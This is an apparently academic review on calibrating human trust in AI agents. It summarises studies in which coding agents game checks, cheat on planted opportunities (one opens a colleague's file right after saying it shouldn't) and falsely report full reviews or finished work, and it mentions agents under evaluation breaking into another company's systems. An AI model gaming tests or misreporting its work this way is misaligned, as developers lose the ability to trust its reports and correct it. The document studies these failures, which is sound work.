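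Blame differs from distrust, and nobody in these studies had to decide whether to use the AI again. Bank hacking is also a serious crime with obvious victims. More people might see a much less dramatic act, such as a model editing a unit test, as a malfunction.

### The dispute over the word "cheating"

The case for calling gaming "cheating" is that the word helps users predict how the agent will behave. "Error" suggests a fault that occurs more or less at random, whereas gaming tends to recur wherever an agent can pass the same kind of check without doing the work. A user who has heard that an agent cheats will inspect the work even when its scores are passing, because those scores can hide gaming.

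This argument does not depend on the agent having a motive. *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes reward hacking, which is a strategy for getting a high score, from deception, which manipulates beliefs by sending signals. But it argues that reward hacking can give rise to deception, and that some cases, such as the CoastRunners boat, already work like a signal that influences the evaluation system. This example stretches the idea of deception a long way, because a scoreboard has no beliefs and the game did offer the points that the boat collected.

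Kox and colleagues give the main reason for avoiding words like "cheating". Like Lee and See, they hold that an artificial agent has no intentions beyond those of its developers, and they add that robots do not act from human motives such as greed. On this view, people who say the boat cheated are blaming it for a reward that OpenAI chose. The word also suggests the wrong remedy, since a promise to behave better changes nothing if the reward and the check stay the same. And it may make users too suspicious. In the example with Bayes' rule, one fake destroyed the agent's reputation for honesty because the user assumed that dishonesty is a general trait. But an agent that games unit tests might still summarise documents accurately, in which case distrusting its summaries would be undertrust.

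Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that using the word need not excuse developers. When they added a developer who had skipped the security tests, participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. The AI's ratings stayed much the same, while the user's fell. People can apparently hold both an agent and its developer responsible, provided they are told what the developer did.

The objection to calling gaming "cheating" is weaker when the agent also reports on its work, because the report may lead a person to believe something false. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) says that researchers must distinguish reliability failures from strategic deception, but that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even if every stated fact is true. For example, an agent that has rewritten the tests can truthfully report that "all tests pass." The user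 should stop taking such statements at face value, whatever led the agent to make them.

Both sides are partly right. Calling the behavior "cheating" helps people predict what the agent will do, but it explains the cause poorly. A plainer description can do both, such as saying that training rewarded this agent for passing tests and that it will probably edit the tests again if it can. Users can then see what to check and developers what to fix, without anyone making claims about the agent's motives.

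### A direct test

There seems to be no experiment yet that compares gaming with honest error directly. The study by Kox and colleagues comes nearest, but its guide openly stated a priority and did not exploit a check. A better test would give people an agent to do a series of small data or programming tasks, each with an automatic check, and pay them for work that was really finished. They could inspect any result for a small fee. In every group, the same few tasks would pass the check without being complete, at the same points and with the same losses. Only the account of the cause would differ:

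- The agent tried to do the task, and a weak check missed its mistake.
- The agent rewrote the check so that unfinished work would pass.
- The agent "cheated" by rewriting the check.
- The agent rewrote the check, and its training had rewarded it for passing checks.

The experimenters would give these accounts themselves, so that no version contained a hidden apology. They would collect ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity before the first failure and after each one, to avoid the problem of the missing baseline. Carro and Lagnado calculated that comparing two groups requires 64 people in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The four groups would therefore need about 256 people.

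The most useful measure would be which tasks people paid to inspect. If they read gaming as a competence violation, they should inspect more tasks of the kind that went wrong. If they read it as an integrity violation, they should also inspect unrelated tasks and give less weight to the agent's own reports. In later rounds, the agent should continue to make occasional mistakes in the error group and to game wherever a check allows it in the other groups. Participants' earnings would then show which description helped them decide what to check.

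## Coding agents that report success they did not achieve

In the experiment proposed above, researchers would tell people what an agent had done, but developers usually have to learn this from the agent itself. A coding agent may edit many files and run many commands, then write a short report on its work. If training has taught the agent to make its work look finished, its reports will lead developers to trust the work more than they should.

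### From the reward to the report

Training rewards a coding agent when its code passes tests or when a judge, often another language model, approves the result. The agent learns to do whatever is rewarded, which may include appearing to have finished. The developer then reads the final report but little of the work behind it, and so trusts the agent more than the work justifies.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) points out that training often gives a single reward for a whole run, so a false statement along the way can earn credit as long as the run scores well. Model judges can also reward confident language. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that simulated software environments and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions.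 Its scores from the judges rose, but its predictions became no more accurate. This does not work on every judge. In other tests the paper cites, a fixed persuasive answer that ignored the task won less than 1 percent of its comparisons.

The idea that coding agents learn to overclaim in this way is largely conjecture. The most direct evidence is OpenAI's diagnosis of its o3 model, which made false claims about its actions. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. Smyth and colleagues suspect a wider problem, which they did not test, in which graders rate a report that admits a gap below one that claims to be complete, much as RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing.

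They also describe how overclaiming could arise without any gaming during training. If the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported, the reward never distinguished between finishing a task and reporting it finished. The agent could have learned to do either, and the difference would appear only when the work became long or tedious.

Developers vary in how much they depend on the agent's report. Yang and colleagues describe people who hand over a task and come back to a summary, and others who say what they want and barely review the code, a practice called vibe coding. But Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that nearly 72 percent of surveyed developers said vibe coding was not part of their professional work.

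The effect on trust is an inference, because none of the studies below measured developers' trust before and after a false report. They measure how often agents cheat or misreport and, in one case, how users react.

### How often agents cheat when they can

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tests nine current agents on assignments in ten categories, each with an opportunity to cheat. An agent counts as cheating if it attempts something that violates the assignment's expectation of honest work. Often the prompt does not forbid the act, and the agent has to infer the rule from common sense. In one task, an agent writes a piece for an interviewer who will assess its writing ability, and log files on the machine point to another candidate's submission. The agent cheats if it opens that submission, even if it later admits doing so, but not if it only finds the logs.

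In a protein design task, a checker rejected seven designs by Claude Opus 5. The agent then wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs because using them would misrepresent its abilities, but its next action was to open the file.

| Agent | Cheating rate, average of all ten categories | Cheating rate, software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |
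| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% |

The averages include a sycophancy score, which measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views. In the software engineering tasks, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose history still contains the real fix, and looking for that fix counts as cheating.

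GPT-6 Sol never cheated when fixing bugs, although it cheated in every run of several other categories. A developer who had used it only to fix bugs might reasonably trust it to fix more, but would be wrong to extend that trust to a protein design or a client's report. Trust extended in this way would have low specificity, in Lee and See's terms.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating, but the size of the effect varies by agent. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompt, the average cheating rate fell from 47 to 3 percent for GPT-6 Astra, from 46 to 13 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, from 37 to 17 percent for Muse Spark 1.3, and from 75 to 59 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A politer reminder, which asked the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, had a weaker effect on the first three, and Gemini's rate rose to 80 percent. Phan and colleagues warn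 that tests with an explicit ban may underestimate cheating in ordinary work, where people seldom think to include one.

Small changes in the set-up can also affect how often an agent cheats. In a separate chess test, the prompt originally said that the researchers wanted to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess programs, which no agent can do by its own play. When the researchers changed this to its chess ability "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90 to 15 percent. Muse Spark's average cheating rate rose from 42 to 97 percent when it ran in general-purpose agent software instead of its maker's own. A published rate therefore applies to a model with particular software and instructions, and may be a poor guide to how far a developer should trust the same model in another set-up.

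Cheating is probably less common in everyday work than these figures suggest, because the researchers planted the opportunities. In several categories, honest work could not succeed. The checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejected the true number of pieces and accepted only an unrelated number hidden in the files, and the protein checker accepted only planted sequences. An agent whose honest answers keep failing has more reason to look for a shortcut than one that is making progress. A low score is also only limited reassurance, because it shows only that the agent ignored these particular opportunities.

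### Reviews that left files unread

CheatBench mainly measures what agents do, which a user might still learn from an honest report. Smyth and colleagues tested the reports directly with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks that require an agent to review a collection of files. The tasks were to plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog, vet a set of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security, check the configuration of some infrastructure, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Each task's files fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and all the tools worked.

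Eight commercial models worked in their makers' own command-line software, and four models with publicly available weights worked in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one of the files completely unread.

The test for having read a file was lenient. An agent counted as having "touched" a file if it saw a single line that appeared nowhere else in the material, whether it opened the file or a search returned that line. The researchers chose this rule because an agent may sensibly search for what matters instead of reading everything. The rule makes the agents look more thorough than they were. Only 19.3 percent of runs read every unique line, and 17.8 percent of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. An agent that skimmed every file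 but claimed to have read them all in full would not count as overclaiming.

A program could count the files but not judge the reports, so Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. It received each agent's final message and saved report, along with a list of the files the agent had and had not touched, and decided whether the agent had admitted skipping files, left this out or claimed a complete review. The prompts had asked agents to explain how they scoped the review, so agents that didn't mention the skipped files left out information they had been asked to give.

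| What happened | Runs | Planted defects that the agent failed to report |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread but claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4 percent misled the reader, either by making an explicit false claim or by not mentioning that the review was incomplete. The rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 mostly misled by omission and seldom made an explicit false claim, while most of the other models mostly made explicit false claims.

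Claude Opus 5 ranked among the most honest models, but this result is less convincing because the judge was another Claude model. However, the researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it.

The last column comes from defects that the researchers had hidden in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2 percent of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8 percent of the rest, so the misses came mainly from incomplete reading, not from the false claim. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their users knew that the files still needed checking. The higher miss rate is probably due in part to the proof review, which accounted for many of those runs and had the defects that were hardest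 to detect.

A report that admitted no gaps was poor evidence of a full review. The agent admitted no gap in 988 runs, but it had touched every file in only 366 of them (37 percent). The 988 reports missed about 45 percent of the planted defects. A developer who took each one as a complete review would have trusted most of them too much, and would have found nothing in the reports to correct that.

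Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about the reviews they left incomplete. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited delegating parts of the review to subagents (copies of a model that work under the main one). Delegation led to more complete reviews. But among the reviews still incomplete, the share that misled the reader rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100 percent for the GPT models.

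Before releasing the three GPT-5.6 models in this study, OpenAI had tried to correct o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. In these models, 93.6 percent of incomplete reviews were misleading. The rate without that training is unknown, so this figure does not show that the correction failed. A model might also learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early.

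Smyth and colleagues caution against applying their rates to all agent work. They used large collections of files with scattered evidence partly because simpler material did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Reports in real projects

To study ordinary work, Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers chose to log publicly. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and ended up with 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record of what the agent had done, and another verified the results. At least one claim was "unfaithful" in 162 reports (37.24 percent), and 57 of these contained three or more such claims.

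An unfaithful claim is one that the agent's record contradicts or does not support. This is broader than overclaiming, because it includes miscounts and guesses that the agent presents as facts. It is also much broader than gaming, because an agent can misreport a test result by misreading it, without exploiting anything. The 37 percent figure therefore estimates how often reports are unreliable, and the share due to gaming could be far smaller.

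The researchers also studied a separate set of cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3 percent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had used the wrong repository, so the change the user had asked for never reached the right one. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

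In both cases, the agent had done real work and passed real tests, but the tests did not cover what it claimed. A developer who spot-checked the test results would have found them sound and might have trusted the report more.

After a user objected, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three turns and under six minutes, so a few long disputes raised the averages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90 percent in a random sample from other sessions.

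That comparison overstates the effect of false reports on mood, because the study included these cases only if a user had objected. When the researchers left out each user's first challenge, the figure fell to 30.71 percent, still well above the comparison group. But broken software annoys people whatever the agent reports, and the comparison sessions were not matched for how well the work was going. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the messages do not show that the reports changed anyone's trust.

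Users who notice a false claim may well trust the agent less, but those who miss one have no reason to. Suppose, for illustration, that developers notice the problem in a quarter of the reports that contain an unfaithful claim. They would find fault with about 9 reports in 100 and might conclude that the other 91 were accurate, when only about 63 were. They could be frustrated with the agent and still trust its reports too much.

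*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers a wider range of complaints. The researchers used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 22.58 percent involved an agent that misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Yang and colleagues drew their disputed cases from this collection, so the two studies are not independent evidence about those cases.

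Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The number of episodes per user turn fell over the same period, so this share may have grown only because other faults declined faster. The increase was not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyzed agents in code editors and agents in command-line tools separately. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that training may reward working code and signs of completion because honest reporting is harder to measure.

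In 90.50 percent of episodes, the only visible harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. The model assigned this label after reading each conversation, and nobody asked the developers how much they trusted the agent. Few episodes showed a resolution. Among those that did, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3 percent and needed the developer to object in 91 percent. Agents therefore seldom volunteer the information that would lower a developer's trust to the right level. The study also misses cases where a developer noticed nothing or quietly fixed the fault, so it cannot show how often false reports succeed.

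### Falling trust and rising use

Surveys measure developers' trust more directly. In the 2025 edition of the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46 percent of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 percent trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). A year earlier, 31 percent distrusted it (ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*) and 43 percent trusted it (Tech.co's *Survey*). Stack Overflow's own article gives lower figures for trust, 29 percent, down from 40, and does not explain the difference. While trust fell, the share of developers who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76 to 84 percent, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*.

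The 2026 edition of the survey appeared on 6 October, with 30,903 responses. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6 percent would trust it with important decisions. The 2025 figures measured trust without these conditions, so comparing the two years cannot show whether trust fell further. Use of AI tools is also hard to compare, because the survey changed its question about them and the way it identifies professional developers, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

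A false report can make an agent's work look easier to verify than it is. This can mislead even people who seem well calibrated because they trust AI only when its work is easy to verify. The developer whose agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done" could have confirmed that the tests passed without discovering that the work had gone to the wrong place.

Developers who don't fully trust AI-generated code do not always check it. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports on a Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers, in which 96 percent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to their project. Someone can have slight doubts and check most of the time, which makes the contrast a little less stark. Sonar also sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in the result. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026)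 reports on a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, in which 58 percent of developers said they now had to spend more time reviewing what AI produces. The surveys suggest that many developers check more than they used to but still don't check everything.

None of this shows that gaming caused the distrust. Respondents to the 2025 survey were asked about accuracy, and an agent can be inaccurate without gaming anything. Two thirds complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", according to ADTmag. An agent that learned to satisfy a weak check could produce such solutions, but ordinary mistakes also produce them, and the person reading the code usually cannot tell which was the cause. The survey also covered AI tools in general, including many that never report on their own work.

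Trust may have fallen because the mix of respondents changed, even if no individual developer changed their mind. Respondents choose to take part, and a different group answers each year. As AI tools spread to people who had avoided them, the average user may have become more sceptical.

Gaming can also raise or lower the trust developers report in surveys, depending on whether they notice it, and a survey records only the combined result. Trust could even rise in a year when agents gamed their checks more often and hid it better. To separate the two effects, researchers could follow the same developers over several months, compare their agents' reports with records of what the agents did, and ask about trust before and after the developers learn of each false claim.

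A widely reported incident could affect trust more visibly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Phan and colleagues note that reward gaming contributed to the incident. Stack Overflow collected its 2026 responses between 23 June and 5 August, so some developers answered before the incident and others after it, and the overall percentages do not isolate its effect.

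## Interfaces that show what feedback did to an agent

Some agents learn when a developer corrects them for a false report, but they can learn the wrong lesson. People who have just corrected an agent will probably expect it to improve, so a bad update may leave them trusting it more when they should trust it less. Researchers have tested several displays that show what an agent has learned or how an update has changed it.

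### How a false belief can pass for a preference

Feedback can mislead an agent when the person giving it is wrong about the world. The adaptive search robot, for example, could not distinguish a student who exaggerated the danger from one who cared a lot about health. Most methods that learn a reward from feedback share this weakness. They assume that the person and the agent expect the same results from each action, so they may treat feedback based on a false belief as evidence of a preference.

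Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested the first part of this process, in which beliefs change feedback. Their 211 participants, mostly students at Arizona State University, planned routes for a character called Elfie, who had to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. The researchers' scoring gave 10 points for the cookie and deducted 1 for each step and 100 for a fall. They worked out the best routes for stable ground, where Elfie never slips, and for slippery ground, where she has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole whenever she is next to one.

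Suppose a shortcut saves six steps but crosses three tiles next to holes. On stable ground, the shortcut is better by 6 points. Someone who thinks the ground is slippery puts Elfie's chance of falling at about 0.70 and the average loss at about 70 points, so they send her the long way round. An agent that assumes this person knows the ground is stable can only explain the detour wrongly, as carelessness, a preference for long routes or a dislike of edges.

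Shaheen and colleagues showed participants pictures of grass and ice, then randomly assigned each person to one of the two settings. Participants then read a text describing the ground as either stable or dangerously slippery. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback: they chose between two routes, dragged points on a route to correct it, and placed obstacles that forced Elfie to replan. They never saw her walk, so nothing could correct a false belief. The researchers measured whether the feedback was closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground.

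Compared with the reassuring text, the warning raised participants' danger ratings by 1.33 standard deviations in the grass setting and 0.92 in the ice setting. Participants who rated the danger higher also gave feedback closer to the best routes for slippery ground. The reported effects of the text on feedback add up to about one standard deviation in each group. The change in danger ratings accounted for 0.59 of this in the grass group and 0.33 in the ice group. The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly, so asking for another kind would probably not solve the problem.

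The ratings do not explain the rest of the shift. Some participants may have treated the text as an instruction, although the researchers had worded it as a description of the ground. A single rating is also a crude measure of what someone believes.

The researchers did not train an agent on this feedback, so the experiment does not show that an agent would learn the belief as a preference. The argument that it would is fairly strong, because a method that ignores people's beliefs has to treat the effects of those beliefs as either preferences or noise. Shaheen and colleagues also cite Gong and Zhang (2020), who showed that ignoring mistaken beliefs can lead an agent to infer the opposite of what a person wants.

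The person who caused this fault will have difficulty noticing it, because the agent is doing what they asked when it takes the long way round. They will probably trust it more as a result. Watching the agent take the shortcut safely might change their mind, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious user may never let it try.

### Five rounds of corrections

An update can also make an agent worse even when its user understands the world perfectly well. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) examines whether people notice. The agent in the study moved around a small grid that contained coloured balls, lava and a goal. It gained 4 points for collecting a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants knew these values, so everyone had the same true reward.

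The researchers had trained six policies in advance, each with different weights for the balls and hazards. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent on one board and marked where they would have acted differently. The system then compared policies similar to the current one and proposed the one that agreed most often with all the corrections so far. The agent did not really learn from the feedback, but participants saw it change after they corrected it, much as they would have if it had learned.

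The researchers warned everyone that an update could improve the agent or make it worse. What participants saw next depended on their group:

- The control group saw only a notice that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically.
- The same-board group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- The random-board group saw the two policies side by side on a board that the system picked at random from a set of 18.
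- The salient-contrast group saw them side by side on a board where their scores differed most.

The last three groups then chose whether to keep the update. The analysis covered 280 people recruited online, with 62 to 76 in each group.

When Solomon and colleagues judged the choices by the average score across all 18 boards, the salient-contrast group was right significantly more often than every other group. Its advantage was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. In these cases, it chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for the same-board group, which saw a replay of the same board and accepted more than half of the harmful updates.

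The replay was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that one board. When the update improved the agent, the same-board group judged the local change correctly in 89.8 percent of cases, compared with 77.7 percent for the salient-contrast group.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result on harmful updates to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. But the replay may also have been misleading. The system had chosen the update because it fitted the participant's corrections, so the update was especially likely to look good on the board they had just corrected. In the control group, 74 percent of updates raised the score on the corrected board, but only 65 percent raised the average across all boards. At least 9 percent of updates therefore improved the agent on the corrected board without improving it overall. Someone who accepted one of these after a replay was reasoning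 sensibly from an unrepresentative example. A better test of the explanation would use harmful updates that also looked worse in the replay, because only a bias could lead people to accept those.

The control group made no choices, so outperforming it shows only that choosing with the help of the display was better than accepting every update. The reported test statistics are also too large to come from one score per person, so the analysis must have counted each choice separately. Choices by the same person are not independent, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate, but the gap of 30 percentage points on harmful updates is still large.

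Participants did not seem to notice which display had helped them most. Average satisfaction was 4.98 with the same board, 4.90 with salient contrast and 4.61 with a random board, and the differences were not significant. When asked whether the display helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent, they rated the same-board replay significantly higher than salient contrast (5.06 versus 4.55). A designer who relied on users' opinions might therefore choose the replay, even though it let through more harmful updates.

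### Did the display calibrate trust?

After the five rounds, participants decided whether they or the agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. They also rated the agent's skill from 1 to 7, where 4 meant it was as good as they were.

Solomon and colleagues conclude that salient-contrast demonstrations supported better-calibrated trust, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that people rejected harmful updates. The salient-contrast group delegated to the agent most often, but the difference was significant only against the random-board group (p = 0.02), not against the same-board group (p = 0.068) or the control group (p = 0.078). All three tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double these p-values.

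Even a clear increase in delegation would not show that trust was better calibrated. Some increase was reasonable, because the salient-contrast group had better agents, averaging 9.77 points compared with 8.11 in the control group. But delegating makes sense only if the agent would outscore the person, which the study did not measure. Participants on average rated the agent as less skilled than themselves, even in the salient-contrast group (3.64). If those ratings were accurate, many of the people who delegated would have earned more by playing the game themselves, and the extra delegation may have been overtrust.

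Within the salient-contrast group, people who delegated had better agents than people who did not (p = 0.006), which is closer to what calibration means. The researchers did not see this difference in the other groups, but a significant result in one group and none in the others does not prove that the groups differ.

### Choosing what to show without the true reward

Solomon and colleagues used the true reward to find the board where the two policies' scores differed most. They knew this reward because they had set the points themselves. When a reward is misspecified, nobody has the true reward as a formula, and a developer who did could train the agent on it.

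Using the proxy reward to choose the board could hide the very fault that the display is meant to reveal. Suppose a developer uses the points in this study but forgets the penalty for lava. An update then changes the agent's behaviour on two boards:

| Board | What the new policy does differently | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Collects one more blue ball | +4 | +4 |
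| Second | Crosses two lava tiles to save ten steps | +1 | −5 |

The update does more harm than good. Under the true reward, the difference is larger on the second board, so the user would see the agent walk through lava. Under the proxy, it is larger on the first board, and the user would see only an improvement. A salient-contrast demonstration based on a faulty reward could therefore increase trust in a worse agent.

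One alternative is to look for situations where the two policies act differently, regardless of score. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) introduced a method called DISAGREEMENTS that does this. A program runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would have done. When the two choose different actions, the program lets the second agent follow its own choices for a few steps and records both paths. It then returns the second agent to the point where the paths split and continues. After several runs, the agents swap roles, because each one reaches different situations when it leads.

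Finding these moments does not require a reward. The user compares the two paths and decides which is better, so someone who knows that lava is bad can reject the update even if nobody has written that down. But the comparison does not reveal faults that both policies share. If the old and new agents both walk through lava, they do not disagree there. Salient contrast has the same weakness, since two policies get the same score for the same mistake.

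Agents usually disagree far too often to show every case, so the program must decide which disagreements matter. Amitai and Amir rank them by how much the agents' own value estimates differ between the places where the two paths end. The agents learn these estimates from their training rewards, so at this stage they are estimates of proxy returns. In the lava example, both agents would assign about the same value to the far side of the lava whichever way they had reached it. The crossing would therefore rank low, and the user might never see it. The ranking would have this problem even if the agents had learned to avoid lava, because it ignores what happens along the way.

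A developer could instead show a random sample of disagreements, or rank them by how far apart the agents end up on the board. Neither method would depend on the agents' values, but users would have to watch more clips of trivial differences, such as passing a car on the left or the right, and so might miss the important one.

Amitai and Amir tested their method against HIGHLIGHTS, which summarizes each agent separately. HIGHLIGHTS picks the moments when, by the agent's own estimates, its choice of action matters most. In Amitai and Amir's version, these are the moments when the best action is worth much more than the second best. Two competent agents may act alike at those moments even if they differ elsewhere.

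In the first experiment, 74 people watched clips of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and chose the better of two agents. The three agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs, people who saw disagreements chose correctly significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS. The HIGHLIGHTS group often misjudged the best agent, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs, which they took for indecision. They were about as confident as the other group despite being less accurate.

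The second experiment is closer to the problem of misspecified rewards because its agents were trained on different rewards before driving on a simulated motorway. For example, one reward favoured speed and the right-hand lane, while another favoured distance from other cars. The 45 participants had to say which agent prioritised a given trait more. In one comparison, they did better with disagreement clips than with HIGHLIGHTS summaries, mostly because the summary of one agent happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. In another comparison, some of the disagreement clips were misleading in a similar way. Neither experiment compared an agent before and after an update, and neither measured trust beyond participants' confidence in their own answers.

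### Displays of what an agent has learned to want

Comparing two policies shows how they differ, but not what either one is trying to achieve. Summaries such as HIGHLIGHTS may help because they depend on the agent's own value estimates. A summary of the CoastRunners boat would probably show it turning in the lagoon to hit targets, since those moments matter most to its score, and viewers would quickly see that it wasn't racing. But the same method would probably leave out harm that the reward ignores. For example, an agent with no penalty for crossing lava has no reason to treat a crossing as important.

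Counterfactual images show what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For example, when Pacman avoids the shortest path to a pill, an image might show that he would take that path if a nearby ghost were gone. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generated such images for three Pacman agents trained with different rewards. One agent was trained on the normal game score, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most points. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third only for staying alive.

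Participants saw five situations for each agent and could score up to three points for identifying the object that mattered most to the agent. People without counterfactual images averaged 0.8 points, and people with them averaged 1.65. The improvement was large even though the images were often wrong. When the researchers fed them back to the agents, only 46 to 59 percent led to the intended action.

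Better understanding did not lead to better-calibrated trust. Participants also chose which agent should play for them, first to score as many points as possible and then to survive as long as possible. The images did not significantly affect these choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also needed to know the game well enough to judge which strategy suits which goal. For example, an aggressive agent can eat blue ghosts and outscore one that survives longer, but many people assume that longer survival means a higher score. The images did not increase satisfaction either. With 81 participants in three groups, the study could have missed a small effect on choices.

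Reward decomposition shows how much of each kind of reward the agent expects from an action, usually as a set of bars. A driving agent might expect a large reward for speed and a small one for keeping its distance. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) argues that these values reflect the agent's real decisions because the agent learns them in training. It also discusses an alternative, saliency maps, which a program adds afterwards to highlight the parts of an image that influenced the agent. Huber and colleagues report that people in similar tasks reached 60 percent of the maximum score with reward decomposition and 37 percent with saliency maps, although these figures come from different studies.

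*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 124 participants. Only those who had both saliency maps and reward bars understood the agent significantly better than those who had neither.

A developer can also tell people directly what the reward is. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanations and found that this worked well for both simple and complex rewards, but giving people all or nearly all of the information increased their workload. Abstractions, which leave out some of the detail, were the next most effective and reduced the workload when the reward was complex. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis that presents a series of such experiments, Sanneman (2023) adds that the abstraction has to suit the task and the user.

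Showing users an agent's reward helps them find wrong weights more than it helps them find loopholes. A soldier who learned that the search robot gave health a weight of only 0.3 would know what was wrong with it. But OpenAI knew how CoastRunners awarded points and still did not expect the boat to circle in a lagoon. To spot a loophole, users would need to predict the best policy for the reward, and they often can't. Sanneman makes a related distinction between feature alignment, where the person and the agent care about similar things to a similar degree, and policy alignment, where they would act alike. An agent can seem well aligned on one and not the other, so displays of its reward and its behaviour are useful checks on each other.

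### Showing what the agent is unsure about

An agent can also tell people which part of its reward it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for robots that learn from people's demonstrations of a task. When someone carefully keeps a cup upright, the cup's angle varies little between demonstrations. If the cup's distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too focused on the cup to think about it. The demonstrations alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the robot tells the person it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more information.

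A study tested this with a real robot arm and 12 participants, who knew that the robot should keep a mug upright, stay low over the table, and avoid both the laptop and people. In one condition, the robot named the feature it was unsure of before asking for new demonstrations. In another, it carried out the task as it had learned it before asking. In the third, it asked without giving any guidance.

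Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. With the other two approaches, the new demonstrations made the reward slightly worse, by 0.016 after people watched the robot and by 0.018 without guidance. Watching the robot was no better than no guidance, even though participants knew all four goals. People may therefore struggle to tell from behaviour alone what a robot has failed to learn, which is a problem for displays that show only clips.

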